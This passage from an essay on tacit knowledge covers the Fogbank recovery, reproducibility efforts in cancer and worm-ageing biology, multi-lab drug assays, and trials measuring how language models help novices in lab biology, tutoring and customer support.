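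Fuller records might still have shortened the search. The new team's failures resembled some that the original scientists had noted. Stored samples or routine measurements of old batches might also have shown how the new batches differed. Samples and measurements can preserve a detail by accident, as a photograph of a TEA laser could have preserved the short lead.

The recovery is some comfort to anyone worried about lost skill. NNSA had been producing Fogbank successfully since spring 2008, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported in 2009, and its staff now understood the material better than its original makers had. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which opposes new warheads, concludes that existing programmes are more than sufficient to maintain the old ones. But production had stopped for much less than two generations, and the pilot plant had survived. For people who want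 disarmament to last, the recovery also suggests that lost skill alone is a weak barrier to rearmament. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of the task, along with changes to materials, institutions and the way people think about the weapons.

### Simulation and archives since testing stopped

The Fogbank team could identify a bad batch by examining it. A weapons designer has no equally direct check without test explosions, which the United States stopped in 1992. A designer who was 38 that year, with ten years of experience, would be 72 in 2026. Most of the generation that MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed must have retired, leaving their successors to rely on simulation, smaller experiments and old data.

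GAO reports that in 2000 the Los Alamos computer models could not show conclusively that a substitute would work exactly as Fogbank did. The Navy also preferred Fogbank because it had a record of successful nuclear tests. By 2007 the models were good enough for NNSA to start developing the substitute, which it planned to certify by the end of 2009. But designers had adjusted their models to fit earlier test explosions, so the models should be less reliable for a new material or an unfamiliar design than for weapons close to those already tested.

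Archives can also yield more than the original scientists got from them. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Information Issue* (2021) describes how scientists improved their understanding of the first nuclear test, in 1945, by using modern data analysis and historical documents that were new to them. Later scientists can use a measurement to answer questions nobody was asking when it was made, provided that it survives and they can tell what it means.

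Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to preserving, protecting and sharing knowledge, including changes in how it teaches weapons work. In articles from January 2026, the laboratory says that its archive puts old data in context for present use and that its scientists are adapting computer codes. It evidently does not think that storing documents is enough. But these are the laboratory's own descriptions, and they do not establish whether new designers judge as well as those who learned from nuclear tests. One way to find out would be to have new designers predict the results of old tests they had not seen, but a good prediction might depend more on the model than on the designer's judgment, since the laboratories already check new models against old tests.

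## Repeating biology experiments from written protocols

The staff who had to make Fogbank again had few records, none of them written to teach a stranger. Biology papers, by contrast, include a methods section so that other laboratories can repeat the experiment, and most biologists have no military secrets to protect. Since the 2010s, several groups have tested how well these descriptions work, and some have found out what happens when laboratories write down far more detail than a journal would print.

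### What the cancer papers left out

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out in 2013 to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential cancer papers. For each experiment, the team tried to write a complete protocol from the paper and its supplementary files, but could not finish any of the 193 protocols without asking the original authors questions (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*).

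Seventeen experiments needed only a few clarifications. For one of these, the paper left out catalogue numbers for the reagents, the cell density at one step, and some settings for a chemical analysis. Ten experiments needed what the team called extreme clarifications. In one case, the paper left out how many cells to inject into each mouse, how to inject them, and exactly when to take the measurements.

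Most of this is relational knowledge in Collins's sense, since somebody in the original laboratory knew it or could have looked it up, for example by reading a catalogue number off a bottle. The team asked authors for the missing details and rated them extremely or very helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% the authors gave no help or never replied. Longer requests got only slightly less helpful responses (a correlation of −0.20). One author answered a request for details by writing that "a standard procedure was used", which doesn't help a reader whose standard procedure is different.

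The figure of zero out of 193 partly reflects how much detail the project needed. Peer reviewers had to approve the team's protocols before any work began, so the protocols had to specify things that a laboratory repeating an experiment for its own purposes would settle by habit. In one case the team filled a gap with the replicating laboratory's usual way of growing prostate tumours in mice. No paper was complete, but the project did not test how often a competent biologist would have got the result from the paper alone.

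The team published approved protocols for 87 experiments, started 76 and completed 50. Money and paperwork are partly why some experiments were not finished. The team waited more than a year for a legal agreement to receive one piece of DNA, then gave up and made its own. It also dropped some workable experiments early to pay for others that were further along.

The limits of the written protocols became clearer once the experiments began. By then the team had the original authors' answers, often their materials, and the reviewers' approval. Yet 51 of the 76 experiments it started needed changes along the way, and the team could make all the necessary changes in only 21 of those. In one experiment, the tumour cells were supposed to glow inside the mice, and the experimenters would time the start of treatment by the strength of the glow. The mice became ill, but the cells did not glow detectably.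 The team selected brighter cells, ran a pilot study to find a new timetable, and finished the experiment. In another, at least 80% of the cells had to take up an added gene. The team tried new cells, new DNA and the original authors' suggestions, but never reached 80% and stopped. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* covers 11 papers whose experiments the project left wholly or partly undone, many because of unexpected technical problems.

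### Stirring and rocking

A collaboration between two breast-cancer laboratories, in Berkeley and Boston, shows how small the missing detail can be. Hines and colleagues (2014) report in *Sorting Out the FACS* that the two groups used seemingly identical methods, reagents and specimens but could not match each other's cell profiles. To make a profile, experimenters break breast tissue into single cells, label them with fluorescent antibodies, and run them one by one past a laser to record which markers each cell carries.

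The laboratories spent more than a year on the discrepancy. They found the cause when their scientists worked side by side on the same tissue. One group stirred the tissue vigorously while enzymes digested it, and the other rocked it gently for much longer.

This step plausibly matters because, according to *Of Mice and Women*, digestion can take 8 to 15 hours at body temperature, and the enzymes may cut off the surface markers that the antibodies are meant to find. Cells that lose a marker this way can be mistaken for a type that lacks it.

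Each group knew how it agitated its tissue, but neither realized that this was worth mentioning. The case combines mismatched salience with unrecognized knowledge. Collins's remedy of watching each other work succeeded here, but a fuller text might have solved the problem sooner. The Boston group's own protocol, Polyak Lab's *Purification of cells from primary human breast tissue*, calls for "constant agitation", which could mean stirring or rocking, but it also names a stir bar and a heated magnetic stirrer. A reader in Berkeley who saw those words could at least have asked about them. The protocol also tells the user to check the digest under a microscope and stop before the clumps of tissue fall apart into single cells. Judging when to stop takes some experience, even though the instruction is easy to write.

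*Murine mammary stem/progenitor cell isolation* reports a similar problem in work with mice. Fast digestion methods from published studies released very few of one of the cell types the biologists wanted, while a slow overnight digestion worked in batch after batch. The paper concludes only that the fast methods were hard to use without every detail from their developers, not that they were wrong. Like the Chinese silk in the sapphire experiments, the slow method requires less knowledge from the user. Writers can sometimes help strangers succeed by choosing a forgiving procedure instead of describing a delicate one better.

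### Worm lifespans in three laboratories

The best evidence for writing protocols carefully comes from research on ageing in *Caenorhabditis*, a genus of tiny worms that live for about three weeks. Gordon Lithgow's group had reported lengthening the worms' lives with drug-like compounds, but David Gems's group reported in 2003 that it could not get the same result. That failure led Lithgow to join an effort to standardize the testing, according to a news report quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Coverage of the Caenorhabditis Intervention Testing Program*. The program began in 2013 with laboratories in California, New Jersey and Oregon.

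*Automated lifespan determination across Caenorhabditis strains and species* points out that people need training to score worms correctly in lifespan experiments, even though the procedure looks simple. The experimenter puts worms on plates, comes back regularly and counts the dead.

Lithgow, Driscoll and Phillips (2017) describe in *A Long Journey to Reproducible Results* how much their three laboratories had to standardize. They bought reagents from the same production lots and changed lots on the same day. They raised worms and the bacteria the worms eat from common stocks, bought the same incubators, and fixed where each flask stood in the sterilizer. They wrote an app so that nobody copied measurements from paper.

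They also spent an hour of one teleconference on how to pick up a worm, because some batches lived a day longer when technicians handled them more gently. After hundreds of emails, the laboratories had agreed on a technique, but their results still differed by three days. They then found that one laboratory counted a worm's age from hatching and the others from when the egg was laid. Worm eggs hatch within about a day, so this can hardly explain the whole gap, but it is a pure case of mismatched salience, since everyone had written "age" and assumed that the others meant the same thing.

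After more than a year of pilot experiments, the systematic differences had almost gone. Lucanic, Plummer and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of genetic background and experimental reproducibility on identifying chemical compounds*, then followed more than 21,000 untreated worms from 22 strains and divided the variation in lifespan among its sources:

| Source of variation | Share of the total |
|---|---|
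| Species and strain | About 20% |
| Consistent differences between laboratories | Effectively none |
| Particular species or strains faring differently in particular laboratories | About 7% |
| Repeat trials and plates within one laboratory | About 15% |
| Individual worms, unexplained | 57% |

The average gap in lifespan, which had been three days in a life of about 20 days, was now too small to detect. Differences between individual experimenters had also disappeared, so the laboratories had evidently passed on whatever the gentler technicians did.

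No laboratory knew how to control the variation that remained. Results from the same assay a month later could differ as much as results from another species. Some strains seemed to have two modes. In one strain, a batch of worms either died early in large numbers or lived long, with nothing in between, and the team could not trace this to the investigator, the site, the batch of reagents, the temperature or the humidity. A University of Oregon announcement quotes the team's conclusion that too few repeat trials could explain failed replications even when everyone follows the same method. Someone who ran the experiment only once might therefore get a different answer despite having a perfect protocol and making no mistakes.

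Driscoll credits the documentation. In a statement from the Buck Institute, Lithgow's institution, she says that the laboratories came close to identical results by recording everything they did "in unprecedented detail", and she asks journals to stop limiting the length of methods sections. But the finished protocol came out of a long conversation among people who already knew how to do the assay. *NIA Caenorhabditis Intervention Testing Program* (Driscoll, Sedore and colleagues, 2025) describes the steering committee that oversaw them as working by consensus. The 2017 study had no fourth laboratory that received only the finished text, so it cannot show what the text would have achieved on its own. Still, a good deal of the conversation took place by email, so much of what the laboratories learned from each other came through writing in which both sides could ask questions. A phone call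 had similarly helped the American group that was building a laser from an unusually complete article.

The program has continued on this basis, and by December 2024 it had tested more than 75 compounds in 891 trials. Driscoll and colleagues say it has moved away from plant extracts and other substances of variable composition because nobody could repeat the results precisely. Even an excellent protocol is of limited use if samples with the same label differ in composition.

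### Five centres with the same cells and the same protocol

Another consortium measured how much results can differ between competent laboratories that start with a detailed protocol. In *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays*, Niepel, Hafner and colleagues (2019) had five American research centres test eight drugs on one line of breast cells. One centre sent the others identical cells, drugs and media supplements, along with a protocol containing the kind of advice sociologists expect papers to omit. Under the protocol, users leave the plates on a bench for 20 minutes, because a vibrating incubator shelf makes the cells settle unevenly. It also recommends a plastic food container lined with moist paper towels and gives the angle at which to hold the pipettor.

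The results still differed by up to 200-fold in the dose needed to slow the cells' growth by a set amount. To see how this could happen, it helps to know how the centres measured growth. They compared the number of living cells at the start (x₀), at the end with the drug (x), and at the end without it (x_c):

GR = 2^(log₂(x/x₀) / log₂(x_c/x₀)) − 1

A GR of 1 means that the drug had no effect, 0 means that the number of cells stayed the same, and a negative value means that cells died. In an invented example, a well starts with 750 cells and would reach 3,000 without the drug, but ends with 375 living cells and 400 dead ones. The correct GR is about −0.29. If the software counts the dead cells as living, the GR is about 0.02, and a drug that kills cells appears only to stop them multiplying. At least one centre's image-processing software did count dead cells, and its values stayed above zero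 for drugs that gave negative values elsewhere.

Another centre inferred the number of cells from a common kit that measures ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, instead of counting them. Results from the kit and the microscope agreed almost exactly for one drug, but differed by about 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1 for two others. The protocol had listed such kits as an acceptable alternative, with a warning that a drug might change the reading without changing the number of cells. The centres did not appreciate how much this mattered because, as Niepel and colleagues admit, everyone believed that counting cells was too simple for the choice of method to make a difference.

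How people plated and counted the cells mattered more than genetic differences between cell stocks, which the researchers had expected to be important. Comparing the centres' data did not reveal the causes of the discrepancies, since most of them did not recur reliably, so one centre had to examine the assay systematically, part by part.

Once it had done so, others could repeat the method more consistently. Two years later a newly hired technician with no experience of such assays matched the earlier results, using new batches of nearly everything. When the centres repeated the work, 90% of their estimates of the effective dose had a standard error within about 2.5-fold, compared with about 1.5-fold for the technician. These figures are not directly comparable with the original 200-fold, which was an extreme value, but the improvement is plainly large. The technician also had training, robots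 to dispense the drugs, and an experienced colleague in the same centre, so the written protocol supplied only part of the skill.

### When the original finding was wrong

A replication can fail because the original result was false, even if the written protocol left nothing out. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) report on the 50 experiments the cancer project completed, which covered 158 effects. About 40% of the replications of positive effects succeeded on most of the project's criteria, compared with about 80% of the replications of null effects. The typical positive effect was 85% smaller in the replications than in the original papers.

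The team designed its experiments to have at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one originally reported. If every effect had been real and that large, and every replication sound, the team should have detected far more of them. Some of the original findings were therefore probably false or exaggerated, as one would expect when journals prefer striking positive results.

Lack of skill could produce much the same pattern, however. An unskilled experimenter will usually weaken a real effect, just as a badly hung sapphire gives a low Q, but can easily reproduce a null result, so the higher success rate for null results is consistent with either explanation. Checks within the experiment help to separate the two. When the mice did not glow or the cells did not take up the gene, the team could see that it had not yet tested the claim. When every such check came out as expected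 and the effect was still missing, lack of skill became a less convincing explanation.

Tacit knowledge can still be a tempting excuse for a failed replication. In one cancer study, reviewers approved the protocol in advance without objecting to its use of different cell lines from the original. After the replication failed to find the effect, reviewers raised the cell lines as a major concern and asked the team to call the result inconclusive, which the team refused to do. The reviewers may have been right about the cells, but anyone can find some difference between two experiments afterwards, and the only way to learn whether it matters is to test it.

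The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative recruited laboratories across Brazil to repeat published experiments that used one of three common methods: a chemical test of cell viability, a way of measuring gene activity, or a maze that tests anxiety in rodents. Because these methods are widespread, a lack of special skill is a less likely explanation for failures to replicate. Between 15% and 45% of the experiments replicated, depending on which of five criteria is used. The initiative's coordinators discuss the results in an eLife interview, *Reproducibility* (2025).

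Many laboratories use these techniques every week, so a low replication rate suggests weak original findings more strongly than the same rate would for a new type of laser. The initiative also aimed to have three laboratories repeat each experiment. If all three find nothing, the original result is suspect, whereas if they disagree with one another, some uncontrolled difference in procedure is more likely to be the cause. Routine methods can still go wrong, however. An independent committee rejected about a third of the replications as invalid, and five centres in the American consortium had already disagreed about how to count cells.

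None of these projects can show what share of failures came from missing detail and what share from false findings. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare laboratory cancer research to a diagnostic test that decides which treatments go on to patients, and conclude that it currently passes many irreproducible findings. They add that nobody knows how often it rejects real effects, or several other things about how well it performs. The safest evidence about written protocols comes from cases in which someone eventually got the result and identified what had been missing. The breast-tissue collaboration, the worm program and the drug-response study are such cases, but the unfinished cancer experiments are not.

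### The cost of writing it down

Much of what the cancer papers omitted would have taken a few minutes to write. One economic explanation is that writing it down wasn't worth the effort. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argue that most knowledge people call tacit could be written down but isn't, for this reason. They also describe groups that once had a written code but have absorbed it so thoroughly that nobody consults it any more. An outsider sees such a group acting on shared understanding and wrongly concludes that the knowledge was never put into words. Cowan, David and Foray accept that some knowledge might be impossible to articulate, but they think it is of little interest to economics.

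Good papers can remain incomplete because recording every detail takes the author time, while the benefit goes largely to other laboratories. If the recording takes 40 hours and later saves five laboratories 20 hours each, the field gains 60 hours but the author loses 40. Niepel and colleagues describe reproducible research as a public good whose costs fall on individual investigators. They estimate that making research reproducible adds about 20% to the cost of a large study. Errington and colleagues warn that reporting standards can reach a point of diminishing returns, after which they become a bureaucratic burden.

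This account fits the cancer papers well. The missing facts were known and easy to provide, and many authors provided them once someone who needed them asked. If the account is right, documentation should also improve when the writer and the reader share the benefits, as they did in the worm program, where the three laboratories shared a funder and a reputation.

The economists' claim that knowledge goes unwritten because writing it down costs too much fits the breast-tissue case less well. Neither laboratory knew that a sentence about stirring was needed, so neither could have decided it wasn't worth writing. Discovering the need for it took more than a year's work. The economists can reply that the search is part of the cost of codification. That is reasonable, but it stretches the claim a long way, since almost any unwritten knowledge could then count as too expensive to write. The remedy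 also changes when nobody knows what needs to be written. Paying authors to write longer methods sections would have produced the catalogue numbers, and perhaps by luck a mention of the stir bar, but it would not have told the five centres which of the many sentences in their protocol to take seriously.

Other critics object on principle. Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why All This Fuss about Codified and Tacit Knowledge?*, argue that codifying a skill rarely captures all of it, and that the written version is not the same as what the skilled person could do. Nightingale (2003) argues, in a point close to Ryle's regress, that a code is useless to someone without the background ability to interpret it. These arguments seem right, but they place no limit on how much text can help a reader who already has that background, and every laboratory in these studies had a good deal of it.

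Few of the skills in these biology experiments were clearly impossible to put in writing. The most likely candidates are the touch needed to move a worm without harming it and the ability to see when tissue has been digested enough. Even so, three laboratories came to handle worms in the same way, although the people involved practised and discussed the technique as well as reading about it. Where this kind of judgment was hard to teach, laboratories often used equipment instead. The drug-response group used robots to dispense its compounds, and the worm program now also uses machines that record when worms die.

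## Novices taught by language models in laboratory work and tutoring

Readers cannot ask a methods section questions, and much of what the biologists were missing came to light only when somebody asked. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer written questions at any hour. If written instructions fail mainly because readers cannot question them, a novice with a language model should do much better than a novice with a library. Researchers have tested this on newcomers to a biology laboratory and to mathematics tutoring. The laboratory novices gained little that researchers could measure with confidence, while the tutors gained more.

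### Eight weeks in a laboratory without a teacher

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The trial tested whether language models could help untrained people acquire laboratory skills that might be misused. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, though about half came from biological subjects. They attended four-hour sessions five days a week for eight weeks. Active Site assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

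The staff gave both groups safety training and told them the goal of each task, but did not teach them how to do it, provide protocols or explain the equipment. Participants could read online forums but not post on them, and Active Site blocked email and messaging. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

There were five tasks, all using materials that do not cause disease. The main measure was whether a participant completed three of them, which Hong and colleagues call the core sequence. This was the trial's "most demanding measure", according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

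| Task | Succeeded with internet only | Succeeded with internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| DNA assembly | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% |
| Core sequence (cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production) | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In the last row, five people without models and four with them completed the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if the models had doubled the odds of success. It therefore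 provides very little evidence about whether models help novices complete the whole sequence.

The cell-culture result is better evidence. If the models made no difference, an advantage at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance 2.5% of the time. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, and excluding people who dropped out can make randomized groups less alike.

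After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in one statistical model that accounted for task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from moderate harm to a large benefit.

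They also divided the four later tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group reached each step. The group with models was ahead at every step except the final step of DNA assembly. The probability that models helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96% across the tasks.

Differences between people seem to have mattered a good deal. If success at each of the three core tasks had been unrelated to success at the others, only 1% to 2% of either group would have completed all three. Several times that many did, so the same people tended to succeed at more than one task, partly because nobody could start virus production without first managing cell culture. Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning predicted success at cell culture, but how much people used the models did not.

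### Videos and a missing teacher

When Active Site asked participants what had helped them, both groups named YouTube more often than any other resource, including any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration is better than text for conveying laboratory skills such as keeping cultures sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. This would be ostensive knowledge in Collins's scheme. A physicist in 1971 had to travel to see a working TEA laser, but the novices in Cambridge could watch a technique on screen as often as they liked.

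The ratings are weaker evidence for video than they seem because video was compared with each model separately, and people who credited AI could have divided their answers among several products. The group with models also used them more than any single website. People who searched YouTube more did somewhat better at cell culture, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial cannot show how much a human teacher would have added, because neither group had one. A third group with an experienced technician in the room would have tested the effect of personal contact directly. Even so, more than half of the internet-only group learned cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be harder because biologists usually learn it from a mentor. The novices had unlimited attempts and an objective count of living cells after each one, much as the physicists in Glasgow had a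 new Q reading after every change to the suspension. Repeated attempts with quick feedback can evidently replace some of what a mentor would provide.

### Wrong advice before the bench work began

Some commentators thought the trial confirmed that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, while others thought the models had not been good enough. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for evidence in the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They worked with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the research institute RAND.

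One part of the DNA assembly task needed no manual skill. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right components and a suitable method, which they could do entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the group with language models appeared to have chosen correctly and 12 of them went on to succeed, so the other 44 seemed to have failed at the bench.

According to the notebooks, many of the 56 had requested several components, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted 27 people who used the wrong components in their last attempt, four of whom had never requested the right ones. Another four used the right components with the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, or 41%, about twice the rate that the original count implied.

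This makes the manual part of the task look easier, though the 41% is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. The count uses each person's last attempt, so someone who started with a good plan, failed to carry it out at the bench and then switched to a bad one would count as a planning failure. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people with wrong plans might have failed anyway. They also don't give the same count for the internet-only group, which succeeded at this task slightly more often than the group with access to models.

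The models often named the wrong component when the right one could have been written in one line, so tacit knowledge is not needed to explain these errors. The novices lacked the background to notice them. Hong and colleagues make a similar point about expertise in general, that a trained biologist can recognize a bad answer and ask a sharper question, while a novice may not know that anything is wrong. Ryle's stupid chess player has the same trouble with maxims, although his maxims are true.

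Novices also had to decide what to tell the model, which had no information about the bench except what they typed or photographed. Two-fifths of them never uploaded an image. An experienced colleague standing beside them would have seen a mistake without being asked, and this kind of direct observation is Collins's remedy for mismatched salience. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

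### Newer models and tasks on a screen

AI companies have since replaced all the models in the trial. OpenAI released GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended, so participants did most of their work with its predecessors. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found. They also think the 2025 models handled badly worded questions much worse than the 2026 models do.

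A commentary from METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, treats the result as a snapshot of mid-2025 and proposes repeating such trials about twice a year. Its writer helped run the trial, which cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, so repeating it that often would be a large undertaking. In November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. They expect such trials to find larger gains, which is plausible, but their evidence is that the models now give better answers, which doesn't establish how many more novices would succeed at the bench.

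Novices have gained much more from models in biology tasks done on a computer than in laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with models were about four times as accurate (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). Scores from experts using the internet were available for four of the sets, and the novices with models did better than the experts on three of them.

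The novices did not necessarily learn biology. The models often scored higher on their own than novices did with their help, so some novices would have done better by copying the model's answer. A person can give a correct answer on a screen without understanding it, but has to carry out a laboratory procedure personally.

### Guidance drawn from expert tutors' replies

The laboratory novices relied on what the models already contained. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, instead gave a model records of skilled people at work and had it write guidance for beginners. The records came from online mathematics lessons for children in first to fifth grade. Each contains a short exchange ending with a child's mistake, followed by the reply a novice tutor actually sent and the reply an expert teacher would have sent.

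In one tutoring exchange, a child said that Mike, who had 4 cookies and ate 3, had 10 left. The novice tutor called it a good try and awarded a point. An expert suggested drawing 4 cookies and erasing the 3 that Mike ate.

The researchers who had collected these records also interviewed four expert tutors about how they respond to mistakes. They turned the interviews into a framework of three steps, each with a list of options: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind that strategy. Cho and colleagues used this framework, the experts' own account of their skill, as the baseline they tried to improve on.

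The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 320 of the records, the most it could take in at once, and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking. It wrote one version freely and another in exactly three steps, to match the experts' account. For a third version, it described expert teaching without seeing any records.

Cho and colleagues then recruited 500 people online who had never tutored mathematics, and kept 456 after excluding those who ignored the instructions or failed an attention check. Participants were in five groups, which all saw the same three examples of expert replies. Four of the groups also received guidance. Everyone then wrote replies to five new mistakes. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The gap in the table is how much higher, on average, the expert's reply to the same mistake scored.

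| Guidance the novices received | Novices | Gap between experts and novices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Written by GPT-4o without any records | 85 | 0.48 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the records, in three steps | 94 | 0.46 |
| The experts' own account, from interviews | 87 | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the records, in any form | 91 | −0.09 |

Novices did best with the guidance that GPT-4o wrote freely from the records, and its advantage of about half a point over the experts' own account is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between these novices and the experts was negative, but its 95% interval runs from −0.78 to 0.61, so it does not establish that the novices matched the experts.

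The comparison with the group that had no guidance is less reliable. The attention check asked people which steps had not been in their guidance, so presumably nobody in the unguided group could fail it. Only one person was excluded from that group, against 6 to 15 from each of the others, so the guided groups may have ended up more attentive. This problem hardly affects the comparison with the experts' account, where similar numbers were excluded.

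### Why the experts' own account did worse

Cho and colleagues present the result as support for Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell. On this view, the experts could not describe part of their skill, and the model recovered it from what they did. The separate scores suggest a more ordinary explanation, since caring improved by about 0.8 points over the experts' account, while the difference in usefulness could be due to chance.

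The best guidance had eight steps. The second was to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and the last was to end with encouragement. A beginner can follow the second step immediately, and about 60% of the replies in this group opened with something like "Good try". The experts had also mentioned encouragement, but only as one item in long lists of strategies and intentions. The guidance written without records also covered the child's confidence and a supportive tone, but only in the seventh and eighth of its nine steps. About 40% of the replies in that group opened with a caring remark.

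So the experts had put this part of their skill into words, but their framework didn't make clear how often or when to use it. That is still a failure to communicate, like that of the drug-response protocol whose users overlooked an important warning among many other instructions. But the framework was meant to describe how experts make decisions, and a page of advice from the same experts for someone about to write five replies might have worked better.

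In a second experiment, Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o write the replies itself, using different guidance each time. Guidance from the records again scored higher than the experts' account, but it did not score clearly higher overall than general teaching tips from two university websites. The general tips did at least as well on caring, but the guidance from the records scored higher on usefulness, by 0.4 and 0.6 points, so it probably contained something specific to mathematics that the general tips lacked.

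In this experiment, the replies scored near or below the experts' own with only one to three records, and their scores rose with more records before levelling off. When Cho and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, the guidance it produced from the records did not help, and the experts' account was better.

GPT-4o wrote most of the guidance and also scored the replies, so it might have given higher scores to replies that followed its own advice. This bias alone cannot explain the whole result, because GPT-4o also wrote the guidance for two of the groups that did no better than the group with the experts' account. Scores from Grok, a model from another company, showed a similar pattern.

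Cho and colleagues also asked eight experienced tutors to rate 40 replies without knowing where they came from. The tutors and GPT-4o ranked the replies similarly for caring (a correlation of 0.79) but agreed less about usefulness (0.54). GPT-4o's scores were therefore most reliable for caring, the quality that improved, which supports the finding that the novices wrote warmer replies. The 40 replies were too few to test whether human judges would rank the five groups in the same order as GPT-4o, and nobody measured whether any child learned more from the warmer replies.

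### Suggestions during customer-support chats

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support workers at a software company that was gradually introducing an AI assistant. The developers had trained the assistant on past support conversations, each labelled with its outcome and whether the worker was a top performer. During each chat, the assistant suggested replies that the worker could use, change or ignore.

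Workers with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled gained the most, in both speed and quality. With the assistant, workers with two months' experience did about as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. The best and most experienced workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. One would expect these results if the assistant was mainly passing on what the best workers already did.

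The workers also seem to have learned from the assistant. When an outage stopped its suggestions, those who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it. The company did not assign the assistant at random, so other differences between early and late users may have contributed to the results. But the study covers months of real work, and its main outcome did not rely on a model to rate the replies.

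### Manual skill, long tasks and strict tests

Text may teach writing better than it teaches manual skills. Tutoring and customer support consist of writing short messages, so the guidance is in the same medium as the skill. Researchers' experience also fits this explanation. According to Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

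In the Active Site trial, the models helped most clearly with cell culture, which takes careful handling and a trained eye, and least with DNA assembly, where many people had made mistakes at the computer. If somatic tacit knowledge, the kind that lies in the body, had been the main obstacle, one would expect the reverse. The models could give good step-by-step instructions for a standard procedure like cell culture, but DNA assembly required a correct answer to a particular problem, which the models of 2025 often got wrong.

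The length of the work probably explains more. A tutor succeeds by writing one good reply, but someone working through a long procedure can do most of it well and still fail. In a hypothetical ten-step procedure, a novice with a 90% chance of getting each step right has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of finishing. If a model raises the chance to 95% at nine steps but gives bad advice that lowers it to 50% at the tenth, the novice's chance of finishing falls slightly, to about 32%. The trial's results were similar in that the group with models did better at almost every step but was no better at completing the core sequence.

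The studies also measured success very differently. A laboratory sample passed or failed against a fixed standard, while the tutors' replies were marked out of ten, with some credit for a kind opening sentence. The laboratory novices with models probably did benefit if partial progress counts, and the tutors might have shown no benefit if the test had been whether a child could solve the next problem. But lenient marking cannot be the whole explanation, because the support workers improved on a measure that their employer cared about.

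The tutors' best guidance and the support workers' suggestions came from records of skilled people doing the same job, and neither group had to ask for this help. The laboratory novices, by contrast, had to question models that had no such records from their laboratory. The tutoring experiment included a similar condition, in which GPT-4o wrote guidance without records. That guidance scored about half a point lower than the guidance GPT-4o wrote freely with records.

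Records can help with unrecognized knowledge because the expert does not have to know which habits matter. Developers of AI agents use a related approach when they turn records of earlier work into skill files, which are written procedures that an agent loads before a task. But this only works if the habit appears in the record. A tutoring chat preserves every word the tutor sent the child, but a laboratory notebook might record that somebody digested tissue overnight without recording whether they stirred or rocked it. The worm laboratories could have filmed their gentlest technicians, had a model compare the films with those of other technicians and write guidance from them, and given that guidance to a newcomer who had never met anyone in the group.

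## AI agents working from papers and written skill files

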